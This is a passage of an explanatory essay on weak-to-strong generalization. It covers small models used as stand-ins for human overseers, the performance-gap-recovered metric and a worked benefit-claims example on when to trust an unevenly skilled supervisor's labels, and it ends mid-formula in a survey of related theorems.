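# Small-model supervisors and unevenly skilled human overseers in weak-to-strong generalization

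## How small models stand in for human overseers

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model becomes more accurate than the supervisor whose labels it was trained on. AI safety researchers study it because people increasingly have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. In the usual experiment, a small language model stands in for the human supervisors, and a larger model learns from its labels.

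The experiment addresses a worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to steer language models. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that this works well as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. But if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, a reviewer cannot establish whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer's label is then partly a guess, and training treats it as correct. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), this problem is already emerging: AI outputs have become longer and more complex, people judge them under time pressure, and training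 carries their mistakes into the system.

A capable model trained on faulty labels could learn to copy them, errors included. But it has already learned a great deal from its pretraining text. If it can write complicated code, it plausibly also has what it needs to tell whether code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to indicate which skill to use, rather than teach it, and some wrong labels may do little harm. Burns and colleagues set out to measure the extent to which this is true.

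### The substitute experiment

The procedure has three steps:

1. Tune a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, making whatever mistakes a small model makes.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its training data.

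Burns and colleagues turned 22 text datasets, on subjects such as science, ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. They split each dataset in half, fine-tuned the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They also used chess puzzles, where the model must find the best move, and conversations where it must predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every setting, though it often fell well short of the ceiling.

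To put a number on "how much less", they define the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5, because the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A PGR of 1 means the student reaches the ceiling despite the faulty labels, and a PGR of 0 means it does only as well as its supervisor. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

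This set-up needs no human participants, so researchers can test ideas quickly, and because the correct answers are known, they can tell clearly whether an idea worked. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, in which AI agents search for better training methods, still uses the set-up and the PGR score, with a small model from the Qwen series teaching a larger and newer one.

### Uniform, uneven and reversed gaps

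A capability profile lists how well a person or model performs on each skill, rather than giving one overall score. The small models in the 2023 experiments have unusual profiles. They share their general architecture and pretraining data with the large models, and differ mainly in the computing power used to train them. A small model has no source of knowledge that the large one lacks, and it has learned less from the same data, so we would expect it to be worse at nearly every skill.

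*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) provides some indirect support for this. It estimates the abilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions. The profiles differ in overall level but have broadly the same shape, with language and memory for facts near the top for most systems and action planning near the bottom. Because the comparison is across systems rather than within one family, it makes the expectation plausible but doesn't settle it. Shared ancestry is also better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size, which can vary from task to task. Even the direction can reverse, as on some datasets Burns and colleagues mention, where larger models do worse despite training on correct labels. Still, "worse at everything by a similar margin" seems a fair idealisation of average scores on whole tasks.

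Unlike small models, human overseers can be better than the AI at judging some parts of its work and much worse at judging others. Suppose a project manager at a software firm is overseeing an AI system that is writing an online booking page for a veterinary clinic. She has sat through the meetings with the clinic, and the receptionist has told her that the rule against double bookings does not apply to litters of puppies. The AI has only a two-line specification. She is therefore a better judge than the AI of whether the page does what the clinic wanted, but she cannot read the code, so she could only guess whether it leaks customers' addresses.

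Four terms cover the possibilities:

- **Uniform gap:** the supervisor is worse than the student on every skill, by a similar margin.
- **Uneven gap:** the supervisor is worse on every skill, but by very different margins.
- **Reversed gap:** a skill on which the supervisor is better than the student.
- **Jagged profile:** a comparison of two profiles in which some gaps are reversed and others are large.

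The manager and the AI form a jagged profile. The invented numbers below are for her and two other supervisors, all overseeing an AI whose strong ceiling is 80% on every skill.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Client's wishes | Page layout | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform gap | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uneven gap | 75% | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Jagged profile | 95% | 50% | 35% | 60% |

If the test has equally many questions on each skill, all three supervisors score 60%. If each of their students then reached 70%, all three experiments would have a PGR of 0.5. But in the last case, a student that learned to ignore its supervisor would discard the best available information about what the client wants.

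Computing PGR separately for each skill does not fully fix this, because the formula is meant for cases where the ceiling is above the supervisor. Suppose that on one skill the supervisor scores 80%, the ceiling is 70% and the student reaches 75%. PGR is −5/−10, again 0.5, even though the student is less accurate than the labels it learned from. When the ceiling is below the supervisor, one has to look at the accuracies themselves.

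### Subjects, items and operations

"Skill" can mean several things, and a gap that looks uniform under one meaning may be jagged under another.

The most familiar differences in overseers' skill are between subjects. A cardiologist can check an AI's claims about heart drugs but may be unable to check its claims about contract law. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the premise that once AI systems surpass people, no single human expert can verify an entire piece of work. Its method therefore uses partial judgements from specialists in different fields.

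Strengths can also differ between questions within one subject. Two chess players with the same rating will miss different puzzles, and the difference is probably larger between a person and a machine. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles with difficulty ratings based on how human players fared, and they caution that a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa. They also had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, and compared its rankings with human difficulty levels and with the confidence of small models. The measures agreed more closely on mathematics than on some language tasks. For instance, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model. So a small model with the same average score as a group of people could still be a poor guide to which of the people's labels are wrong.

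In the tests reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items. The same thing can happen between models in one family, so the difficulty score that Burns and colleagues built for their text tasks has to allow for a question that a small model gets right and the next size up gets wrong. An overseer can therefore have a lower average than the model it supervises on every task and still be right on some items that the model gets wrong.

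The remaining difference is between operations, and it may be the most important one for oversight. Producing an answer, checking an answer and knowing what was asked for are separate abilities. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and many proposals for overseeing AI rely on checking being easier than producing. Knowing what was asked for requires information about the request that technical skill cannot supply. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* treats this as an area where oversight still needs people, especially in unfamiliar situations where an AI cannot reliably determine what people want.

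The 2023 experiments mostly leave out people's ability to judge what people want. In chess, the best move does not depend on anyone's wishes. In the task of predicting which chatbot reply a person preferred, human raters define the correct answer, so in that sense no model can outperform them. But the supervisor in that experiment is a small model tuned on the raters' choices, and it predicts them less well than the large model can. Using it in place of the raters removes the human advantage from the task where that advantage was clearest.

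### What the comparison leaves out

Burns and colleagues name two "disanalogies", ways in which their experiment differs from the problem it represents.

One difference between small-model supervisors and human overseers is what "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, because they will have learned from so much human writing. A model trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answer its supervisor would give instead of its own best answer. Today's large models have had no comparable practice at predicting small models' mistakes, so they may avoid this problem more easily than future models will.

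The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. The large models learned from text written by people, which very likely contains questions much like the simple science questions in the tests, along with their answers. The student may need only slight guidance to bring out something it has already seen at full human quality. Knowledge beyond the human level would not be present in the training text in the same way, and it could be harder to draw out. Both disanalogies would make the published results too optimistic.

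In the same passage, Burns and colleagues also warn more broadly that the errors of today's weak models may differ in type from the errors people will make. To check this, they suggest having third-grade children (aged eight or nine) supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives only imitation as an example of a disanalogy, and lists fixing the disanalogies among the tasks for future research.

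The two named disanalogies do not include an uneven capability profile, although the list is not presented as complete. The warning about error types is the closest, but a supervisor can make human mistakes and still be worse than the student at every skill, as third-graders presumably would be on most of these test questions. We could learn about human error from their labels, but much less about what happens when the supervisor is better than the student at something that matters.

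### Sandwiching, with and without people

An earlier research design, called sandwiching, kept people in the experiment. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it further and ran a first trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, by training or questioning it, without help from the experts. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

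The standard example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with much outdated research and many uninformed posts. The question is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice. A clinician can check afterwards whether they succeeded, but nobody could do this for a system that surpassed every clinician.

The non-experts in this design, as Bowman and colleagues define them, understand the task and want it done properly but lack some of the skill or knowledge to do it. They are not just weaker versions of the model, and their position is close to that of the project manager at the software firm.

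Such experiments are slow, since recruiting participants and piloting a procedure can take weeks. In 2022, Samuel Bowman therefore separately suggested replacing the non-experts in some of them with a deliberately weakened language model, which could cut a round of testing to hours. He was unsure how much of the original problem this would preserve. If the two models are a smaller and a larger version of the same assistant, their goals may not differ in any interesting way, and then the small one should hand over the whole task. One reader objected that the interesting part of sandwiching was getting information about the goal from the person to the AI. On that view, a small model is a useful stand-in only if it has information the larger model lacks, such as a goal placed in a hidden prompt.

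Burns and colleagues note that their set-up resembles sandwiching. It also speeds up experiments by using small models in place of human overseers. Their small supervisor, however, has no private goal to convey and knows little that the student doesn't. Whether that matters depends on which of a supervisor's labels should be trusted over the AI's own answers when the supervisor is better at some skills and far worse at others. It also depends on whether results from a uniformly weaker supervisor predict what happens with an uneven one.

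## A calculation of which labels to trust when strengths differ

Two supervisors with the same overall accuracy may need to be treated in opposite ways. Suppose a caseworker at a housing office labels benefit claims as eligible or ineligible, and an AI learns from her labels. The claims fall into three regions, which are groups of items on which the caseworker and the AI each have a typical accuracy. In 40% of claims, eligibility depends on the applicant's home circumstances, which the caseworker knows from interviews and the AI knows only from a short file. Another 30% depend on income papers, and the remaining 30% depend on the regulations, where the caseworker is only slightly more accurate than chance.

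| Region | Share of claims | Caseworker | Small model | Student's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home circumstances | 40% | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| Income papers | 30% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| Regulations | 30% | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| All claims | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 87.5% |

The small model is a supervisor included for comparison. Its accuracy is nine points below the student's ceiling in every region and equals the caseworker's overall.

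Suppose the student keeps its own best answer on every claim, whatever the labels, and so reaches its ceiling everywhere. It scores 87.5%, and PGR is 9/9, or 1, with either supervisor. Ignoring the labels does no harm if they came from the small model. But the caseworker's labels are 15 points more accurate than the student on home circumstances, so ignoring them adds a net 6 wrong decisions to every 100 claims.

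The office can avoid this loss by routing by region, using the caseworker's labels for home circumstances and the student's answers for everything else. Accuracy then rises to 0.4 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 95 = 93.5%, and PGR is 15/9, or 1.67. Burns and colleagues expect a student to score between its supervisor and the ceiling, which keeps PGR between 0 and 1, but PGR can exceed 1 when there is a reversed gap.

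The average also doesn't show which regions the mistakes are in. A student that scored 95%, 85% and 80% in the three regions would also average 87.5% and have a PGR of 1, but it would make mistakes on different applicants. Calculating PGR separately for each region doesn't solve this where the gap is reversed. On home circumstances, a student that scores 80% gets a PGR of 1, while one that matches the caseworker's 95% gets 0.

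### Who is right when the two disagree

On a yes/no question, when two parties disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let p be the caseworker's accuracy in a region and s the student's. Suppose also that their errors within the region are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Then the caseworker is right and the student wrong on a fraction p(1 − s) of claims, and the student is right and the caseworker wrong on a fraction s(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives the odds in the caseworker's favour:

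odds that the caseworker is right = [p / (1 − p)] / [s / (1 − s)]

The rule is therefore to follow whoever has the higher odds of being right in that region. On home circumstances, her odds are 19 to 1 and the student's are 4 to 1, so she is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or 83%. On regulations, her odds are 11 to 9 and the student's are 19 to 1, so the student is right in 94% of disagreements. On income papers, the student is right in 69% of disagreements.

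Out of 4,000 claims, the disagreements would divide like this:

| Region | Disagreements | Caseworker right | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home circumstances | 368 | 304 | 64 |
| Income papers | 312 | 96 | 216 |
| Regulations | 546 | 33 | 513 |
| All claims | 1,226 | 433 | 793 |

If nobody knows which region a claim belongs to, the office can use only the bottom row. The student is right in 65% of all disagreements, so the best single policy is to follow it every time. But that policy discards 433 correct labels, 304 of them about home circumstances. If the office can recognise home-circumstances claims, it can follow the caseworker on those, which gains 304 correct decisions and loses 64. The net gain of 240 accounts for the six percentage points that routing added.

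### When the errors overlap

Independence is a strong assumption. The caseworker and the student may read the same misleading file, and some claims are hard for anyone.

With only two parties, overlap between their errors does not change whom to follow. Suppose the student makes every error that the caseworker makes on home circumstances. They now disagree on 15% of the claims on home circumstances instead of 23%, and she is right every time they do. However much their errors overlap, the share of claims that only she gets right exceeds the share that only the student gets right by p − s.

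Overlapping errors make agreement between the two parties weaker evidence that an answer is right. When errors are independent, an answer on home circumstances that both parties support is right 99% of the time. With complete overlap, this falls to 94%, and comparing the two cannot reveal the shared mistakes. Overlap also reduces the gain from finer routing. Someone who could pick the right party in every disagreement would reach 98.3% accuracy on the whole set of claims if errors were independent. If the more accurate party's errors in each region were all shared, the limit would be 93.5%, which routing by region already achieves.

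When there are several supervisors, whether they make the same mistakes can change which label to trust. Say three caseworkers, each 80% accurate on income papers, agree with one another and disagree with the student, which is 90% accurate. If all the errors are independent, the caseworkers' odds multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, against 9 for the student, and the caseworkers are right 88% of the time. If all three learned the job from the same faulty manual and always make the same mistakes, their three labels count as one. The odds are then 4 against 9, and the student is probably right. The multiplication follows the optimal voting rule for independent jurors of unequal skill, which *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) attributes to Nitzan and Paroush.

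A person combining her own view with an AI's can make the same mistake. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the AI's signal is less valuable when it overlaps with the person's own information. If she also believes the two signals are independent, she counts the shared information twice and loses more.

One can check for overlap on a sample of claims with known answers. Two independent parties should agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on a fraction ps + (1 − p)(1 − s) of yes/no items. For home circumstances this is 77%, and any agreement beyond it points to shared errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a refined version of this measure, applied it to 130 language models, and found that more capable models had more errors in common. This is a problem for plans to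 have one AI supervise another.

Errors can also overlap less than chance would predict, and a jagged profile tends to cause this. Across all three regions, the caseworker and the student are both wrong on 1.7% of claims, compared with 2.7% if their errors were unrelated. The small model and the student are both wrong on 3.1%, because both do worst on home circumstances. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves, for a somewhat different set-up, that when human and AI errors are negatively correlated, a joint decision rule can guarantee an expected result at least as good as the expert's. Positive correlation reduces how much of the AI's signal a decision-maker can safely use.

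### Where the knowledge of strengths comes from

Routing worked in the example because we already had the table of accuracies. A real office would have to find out how accurate both parties are on the same groups of claims.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that following whichever party is more confident can be less accurate than following either one alone. This can happen even when both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the answers they hold with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In an invented example with 100 items, a person is 90% confident on the first 50 and gets 45 right, and 70% confident on the other 50 and gets 35 right. An AI is 80% confident throughout, and gets all of the first 50 right but only 30 of the rest. Each gets 80 right in total. Following the more confident party on each item gives 45 + 30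 = 75, while following the less confident party would give 50 + 35 = 85.

The AI's 80% is accurate as an average, but it combines a group of cases where the AI is always right with another where it is right 60% of the time. Neither party's confidence reveals this. The theorem shows that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. It is still safe to follow a calibrated party that is 100% sure. Otherwise, Peng and colleagues conclude, a guarantee requires either independent predictions or data on how the two parties' predictions relate to each other and to the correct answers. They favour collecting the data, since nobody can ensure that a person and an AI err independently.

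For the housing office, this would mean auditing a sample of claims, with the caseworker's label, the student's answer and a verified outcome for each. Routing tests with human participants need the same kind of record. But in the case that concerns safety researchers, verified outcomes may be scarcest where the AI is furthest ahead of people.

Experiments with small models suggest that a way of judging label reliability learned on one dataset can sometimes be applied to another. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether its label was correct. They then applied the network to other benchmarks and trained the student only on the labels the network rated most trustworthy. In multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, one supervisor averaged only 52.6% accuracy,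 but 98% of the labels kept for training were correct. In five of the eight combinations of supervisor and student, the student's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of training on correct labels, and in one they were better.

This is encouraging for small-model supervisors, though it solves only part of the caseworker's problem. The filter became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, and a person has no comparable activations to read. The filter also estimates only the supervisor's reliability, not the student's. A label that is 85% likely to be right is useful if the student would be right 70% of the time, but if the student would be right 95% of the time, the student's answer is the better choice.

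### Gans's model of jagged reliability

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, calculates how much users lose by not knowing where an AI is reliable. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path on which the answers to two tasks differ more, on average, the further apart the tasks are. The AI has the correct answer at certain points and interpolates optimally between them. A Poisson process scatters these known points at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. For a task at distance a from the known point on its left and b from the one on its right, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b), which is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap.

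The average gap between known points is 1/λ. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one because long gaps cover more of the line, so the gap containing a user's task averages 2/λ, twice the overall average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the span at a randomly chosen point on the bridge averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

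A benchmark with one question per gap would therefore make the AI look twice as reliable as it is in use. Adding knowledge at random shortens gaps on average but leaves this ratio at two, so an AI's average score can improve without the AI becoming less jagged.

Gans then calculates the value of knowing the local error. Using the AI's answer is worth 1 minus the ratio of the expected squared error to q, where q is large if mistakes are easy to fix, and the user's alternative is worth 0. A user who cannot see the local error should rely on the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can see it can decide task by task, and gains something however sparse the AI's knowledge is. When q equals 1/(3λ), relying on the AI blindly is worth 0 on average, while relying on it selectively is worth about 0.34 according to Gans's formula, compared with 1 for an AI that never erred.

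Users can learn from experience whose answers to trust on which tasks, but this is slow when tasks vary in many ways, and caution can prevent it. If the caseworker's office never uses the AI's answers on home circumstances, it won't notice when a new version becomes as accurate as she is.

These results are theoretical, and Gans chose Brownian motion because it makes the mathematics tractable. He also assumes that users have an alternative to the AI that is equally good for every task. If the housing office distrusts the student on regulations, however, it falls back on the caseworker's labels, which are 55% accurate there. Oversight is therefore harder than the problem Gans solves, because the office needs to know where the caseworker is reliable as well as where the student is.

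### Is a uniform gap the harder test?

One could argue that small-model experiments are too pessimistic about human oversight. The caseworker and the small model have the same overall accuracy, but choosing by region whether to trust her labels or the student's can bring the result to 93.5%, while with the small model it stays at 87.5%. A method that can't make use of her strengths can still trust the student throughout and do as well as it would with the small model. If so, an overseer with some strengths could only improve the result, and a method that works with a uniformly weaker supervisor should be safe to use with people.

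This is right about what is achievable whenever some gap is reversed. If the caseworker were merely less bad at some things than at others, the disagreement rule would favour the student in every region, and routing by region would gain nothing. But it assumes that someone can find the supervisor's strengths. If the small model's errors were independent of the student's within each region, the small model would be right and the student wrong on about 376 of the 4,000 claims, not far short of the caseworker's 433. Someone who knows only the regions can't use those 376 labels, because the student is more likely to be right in all three regions when the two disagree. The caseworker's advantage comes mostly from her correct labels being concentrated in a region that the office can identify.

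The argument also assumes that the training method uses what is known, and that it does no harm if it can't. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, analyse a model much like the housing example, in which inputs fall into "regimes" with different error rates for a person and an algorithm. Ideal routing picks the better party in each regime. They regard this as unrealistic for human decision-makers, and show that a combination can do worse than either party alone. In one of their examples, the person's average loss, a measure of error, is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5, but a user who leans on the wrong party in each regime ends up with 0.79.

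Big differences between regimes raise the possible gain, and Donahue and colleagues find that beating both parties is easier when error rates vary a lot. In another of their examples, with the same two averages, the combination has a loss of 0.45, but loss rises from 0.35 to 0.46 in the regime where the person was better.

Ordinary weak-to-strong training has no step that chooses the better party. What the student learns from the labels depends largely on how the errors are distributed. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), a student that corrects its supervisor must be unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. Mistakes scattered among correct labels on similar claims meet this condition fairly well, since a student that reproduced one of them would tend to get the similar claims wrong.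 When the mistakes cover a recognisable group of claims, there are no correct labels within the group to contradict them. Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about systematic errors that are easy to learn.

The caseworker's errors are concentrated in regulations, which make up 30% of the claims and 63% of her mistakes. If those mistakes were random, the labels on similar claims would still lean slightly towards the truth. But suppose they all come from applying last year's savings limit to every couple. A student could easily learn the old limit. If it did, and kept its own answers in the other two regions, it would score 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 55 = 75.5%. That is below the caseworker's own 78.5%, and PGR is −0.33. If the small model's errors were scattered enough for the student to correct them all, it would still reach 87.5%.

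This student copies the caseworker on the regulations, where she is weak, and overrules her on home circumstances, where she is strong. A confidence loss, which rewards a student for holding to its own confident answers, would help with the regulations but could make matters worse on home circumstances if the student is confident there too. So a uniform gap is the harder test of how good a result is possible, but passing it doesn't show that a method is safe with an unevenly skilled supervisor.

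### Labels that elicit and labels that teach

The hope behind weak-to-strong training is that labels need only elicit what the student already knows. That hope is reasonable for the regulations, which the student has probably read in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to show it which question to answer. Once it has understood the task, further labels add little.

Home circumstances are different because nothing in the pretraining text shows whether this applicant's brother still sleeps in the spare room. The caseworker's label contains information about the claim that the student doesn't have. The 80% ceiling reflects what the student can do with a short file and a given number of correct labels, so it isn't fixed. Adding the interview notes to the file might raise it, and so might enough labels to show which details in the file go with which living arrangements.

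Her labels do not automatically raise the student's accuracy, though. The 93.5% from routing is the accuracy of decisions on claims she has looked at herself. A student trained on correct labels gets 80% on new claims about home circumstances, and there is no reason to expect more from the same number of her labels, 5% of which are wrong. To do better, the student has to learn more of what she knows, and until it does, the office has to keep assigning those claims to her.

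The usual ceiling is too low when the supervisor can teach the student something. Goel and colleagues propose a higher one that also counts the items only the supervisor gets right. In their experiments with pairs of models, this raised the possible gain over the untrained student from 11.2 to 14.1 points. In the housing example with independent errors, the higher ceiling would be 98.3%. Measured against it, the student that always keeps its own answers has a PGR of 0.45 instead of 1, and routing by region has a PGR of 0.76. Someone who knows only the regions can't close the rest of the gap, because that would require knowing who is right in each disagreement.

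## What the theorems assume about the supervisor

The housing office could use everything the caseworker knew because it kept sending her some claims. In weak-to-strong training, the student learns from her labels and then works without her. Several theorems show that such a student can still be more accurate than its supervisor, and one estimates by how much. These theorems depend on assumptions about what information the supervisor and student each have, and those assumptions fit a small model much better than they fit the caseworker.

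### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Error means the average squared difference from the correct answer. The student has a set of functions it can learn, and training picks the one closest to the supervisor's labels. Usually none of them fits the labels exactly, so some disagreement remains after training. Charikar and colleagues call its average square the misfit, and they prove that

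student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The theorem assumes that the student's set of functions is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. The theorem also assumes that the set contains a function that gives the correct answer everywhere. It places no direct condition on the supervisor, whose labels can come from any function. But the second assumption indirectly excludes supervisors who can correctly answer questions that the student could not learn to answer.

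The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their answers. The supervisor is a point outside the student's set, and training takes the student to the nearest point inside it, called the projection. The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step from the student towards the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor. Convexity guarantees that this step stays inside the set, so the student could not have been at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

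In experiments with randomly generated functions and three datasets on the physical properties of molecules, the student's gain was close to the misfit. The theorem does not cover yes-or-no questions, which make up most of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the approach to classification. It measures misfit by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another.

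### Truths outside the student's reach

An example in the plane shows how much depends on the student being able to represent the truth. Suppose the student can choose only points on the horizontal axis, and the supervisor is at (1,1). The student ends up at (1,0), the nearest point on the axis, and the misfit is 1.

| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
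| (2,0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the truth is (2,0), the supervisor is wrong about both coordinates, and the student reduces the error to 1 by dropping the second. If the truth is (2,1), the supervisor is right about the second coordinate, and dropping it doubles the error. Training is the same in both cases, but the misfit measures an error the student removed in the first case and correct information the student cannot represent in the second.

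With the truth at (2,1), the student and supervisor are a small example of a jagged skill profile. A student trained on correct labels would reach (2,0), getting only the first coordinate right, while the supervisor gets only the second right.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact rule for students whose set is flat, like a line or a plane:

gain = (supervisor's error outside the set) − (truth outside the set)

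Both terms are squared lengths measured at right angles to the set. The gain is 1 − 0 = 1 when the truth is (2,0) and 0 − 1 = −1 when it is (2,1).

Charikar and colleagues' second theorem allows for truths outside the student's set. If the best function in the set has a squared error of ε, the theorem adds a term of order √ε to the limit on the student's error, plus terms that shrink as the number of labels grows. The example in the plane shows where the √ε comes from. If the truth is (2,t), then ε is t², and the gain is (1 − t)² − t² = 1 − 2t, which is the misfit minus 2√ε. The student gains 0.8 when t is 0.1 and nothing when t is 0.5, and it does worse than its supervisor when t is 1. The theorem still holds in all these cases, but it guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is large compared with the added terms.

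They expect the √ε term to vanish as the student becomes more expressive. That is reasonable when the student's limited ability is the obstacle. But the caseworker knows more about home circumstances because of her interviews, and a larger model reading the same short file still wouldn't know who lives in the flat.

Charikar and colleagues also swapped the roles, using a network with eight layers to supervise one with two. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. They next made the smaller network the supervisor again but gave both networks much less pretraining data. The smaller network learned the better representation of the inputs, and the misfit again matched the student's loss. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which network is stronger. In each of these experiments one network was better overall, so the misfit reflected either a gain or a loss.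 If the supervisor were better than the student at some tasks and worse at others, part of the misfit could be gain and part loss, and the total would not show how much of each there was.

This matters because they suggest choosing among supervisors by subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error and taking the lowest result. On two of the three molecule datasets, this rule found the supervisor whose student did best, and on the third it was roughly right. But those supervisors were all much smaller networks with little pretraining. If we applied the rule to the caseworker, we would count lost knowledge as improvement.

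### An easy skill and a hard one

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a supervisor that knows something the student has not learned. Their running example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks, so the student has learned it in pretraining. The language's vocabulary and grammar are easier to learn, but only the supervisor knows them.

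In the model, the correct answer is the sum of an easy part and a hard part:

y = σₑ(x·βₑ) + σₕ(x·βₕ)

The input x is a long list of random numbers. Each β is a direction, which gives the weights for a weighted sum of those numbers, and learning a skill means finding its direction. The functions σₑ and σₕ turn the two sums into contributions to the answer.

Only the easy skill leaves a linear trend in the data. Suppose σₑ(z) = z and σₕ(z) = z² − 1. Larger values of the easy combination go with larger answers, so multiplying each input by its answer and averaging over many examples gives a vector along βₑ. For the hard combination, the values 2 and −2 contribute the same amount to the answer, so their effects on the average cancel and it contains no information about βₕ.

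The supervisor and the student are both networks with two layers of weights. The supervisor starts with random weights and takes one step of gradient descent on correct answers. Moniri and Hassani consider the limit in which the numbers of examples, neurons and input dimensions all grow in proportion. In that limit, the supervisor's first layer aligns with the easy direction, and its alignment with the hard one goes to zero. The student starts with weights that already point partly along the hard direction, and takes one step on the supervisor's labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student's weights are then aligned with both directions.

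The supervisor and student already have different strengths in this case, since the supervisor is better at one skill when training begins and the student is better at the other. Goel and colleagues raise the same possibility when they ask how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75%. A student that combines the supervisor's specialised skill with its own general one can overtake a supervisor that was initially more accurate.

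The theorem covers only a single training step, and it describes the directions in the student's weights rather than how accurate the student becomes. Moniri and Hassani note that training too long on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard skill. Those labels contain almost no information about the hard direction, so fitting them more closely does little to preserve it. Stopping early would protect the hard skill, but stopping too early could leave the easy one half learned, and the best stopping point may well differ between skills. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a similar pairing of a small network specialised to one task and a larger one with prior knowledge, but the larger one trains for many steps.

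In this model, the student can also acquire the supervisor's advantage. Both receive the same input, and correct labels would teach the student the easy skill too, so the reversed gap at the start is gone once the student reaches its strong ceiling. The student can't acquire the advantage the caseworker gets from interviewing applicants, because no direction in the student's input corresponds to what the applicants said.

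### Which labels carry the signal

The supervisor's labels are rarely all equally good, and two accounts describe which of them help the student correct the rest.

As the housing example suggested, a student is more likely to correct a wrong label when similar items are labelled correctly. Lang and colleagues formalise this idea. They call similar items, such as two paraphrases of the same text, "neighbours", and say that "expansion" holds when mislabelled items have many correctly labelled neighbours. They measure expansion by a number c. If c is 0.8, a large set containing half of the correctly labelled items must have more than 40% of the mislabelled ones among its neighbours.

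For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and that fits the labels reasonably well, the limit on its error within a group of items is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

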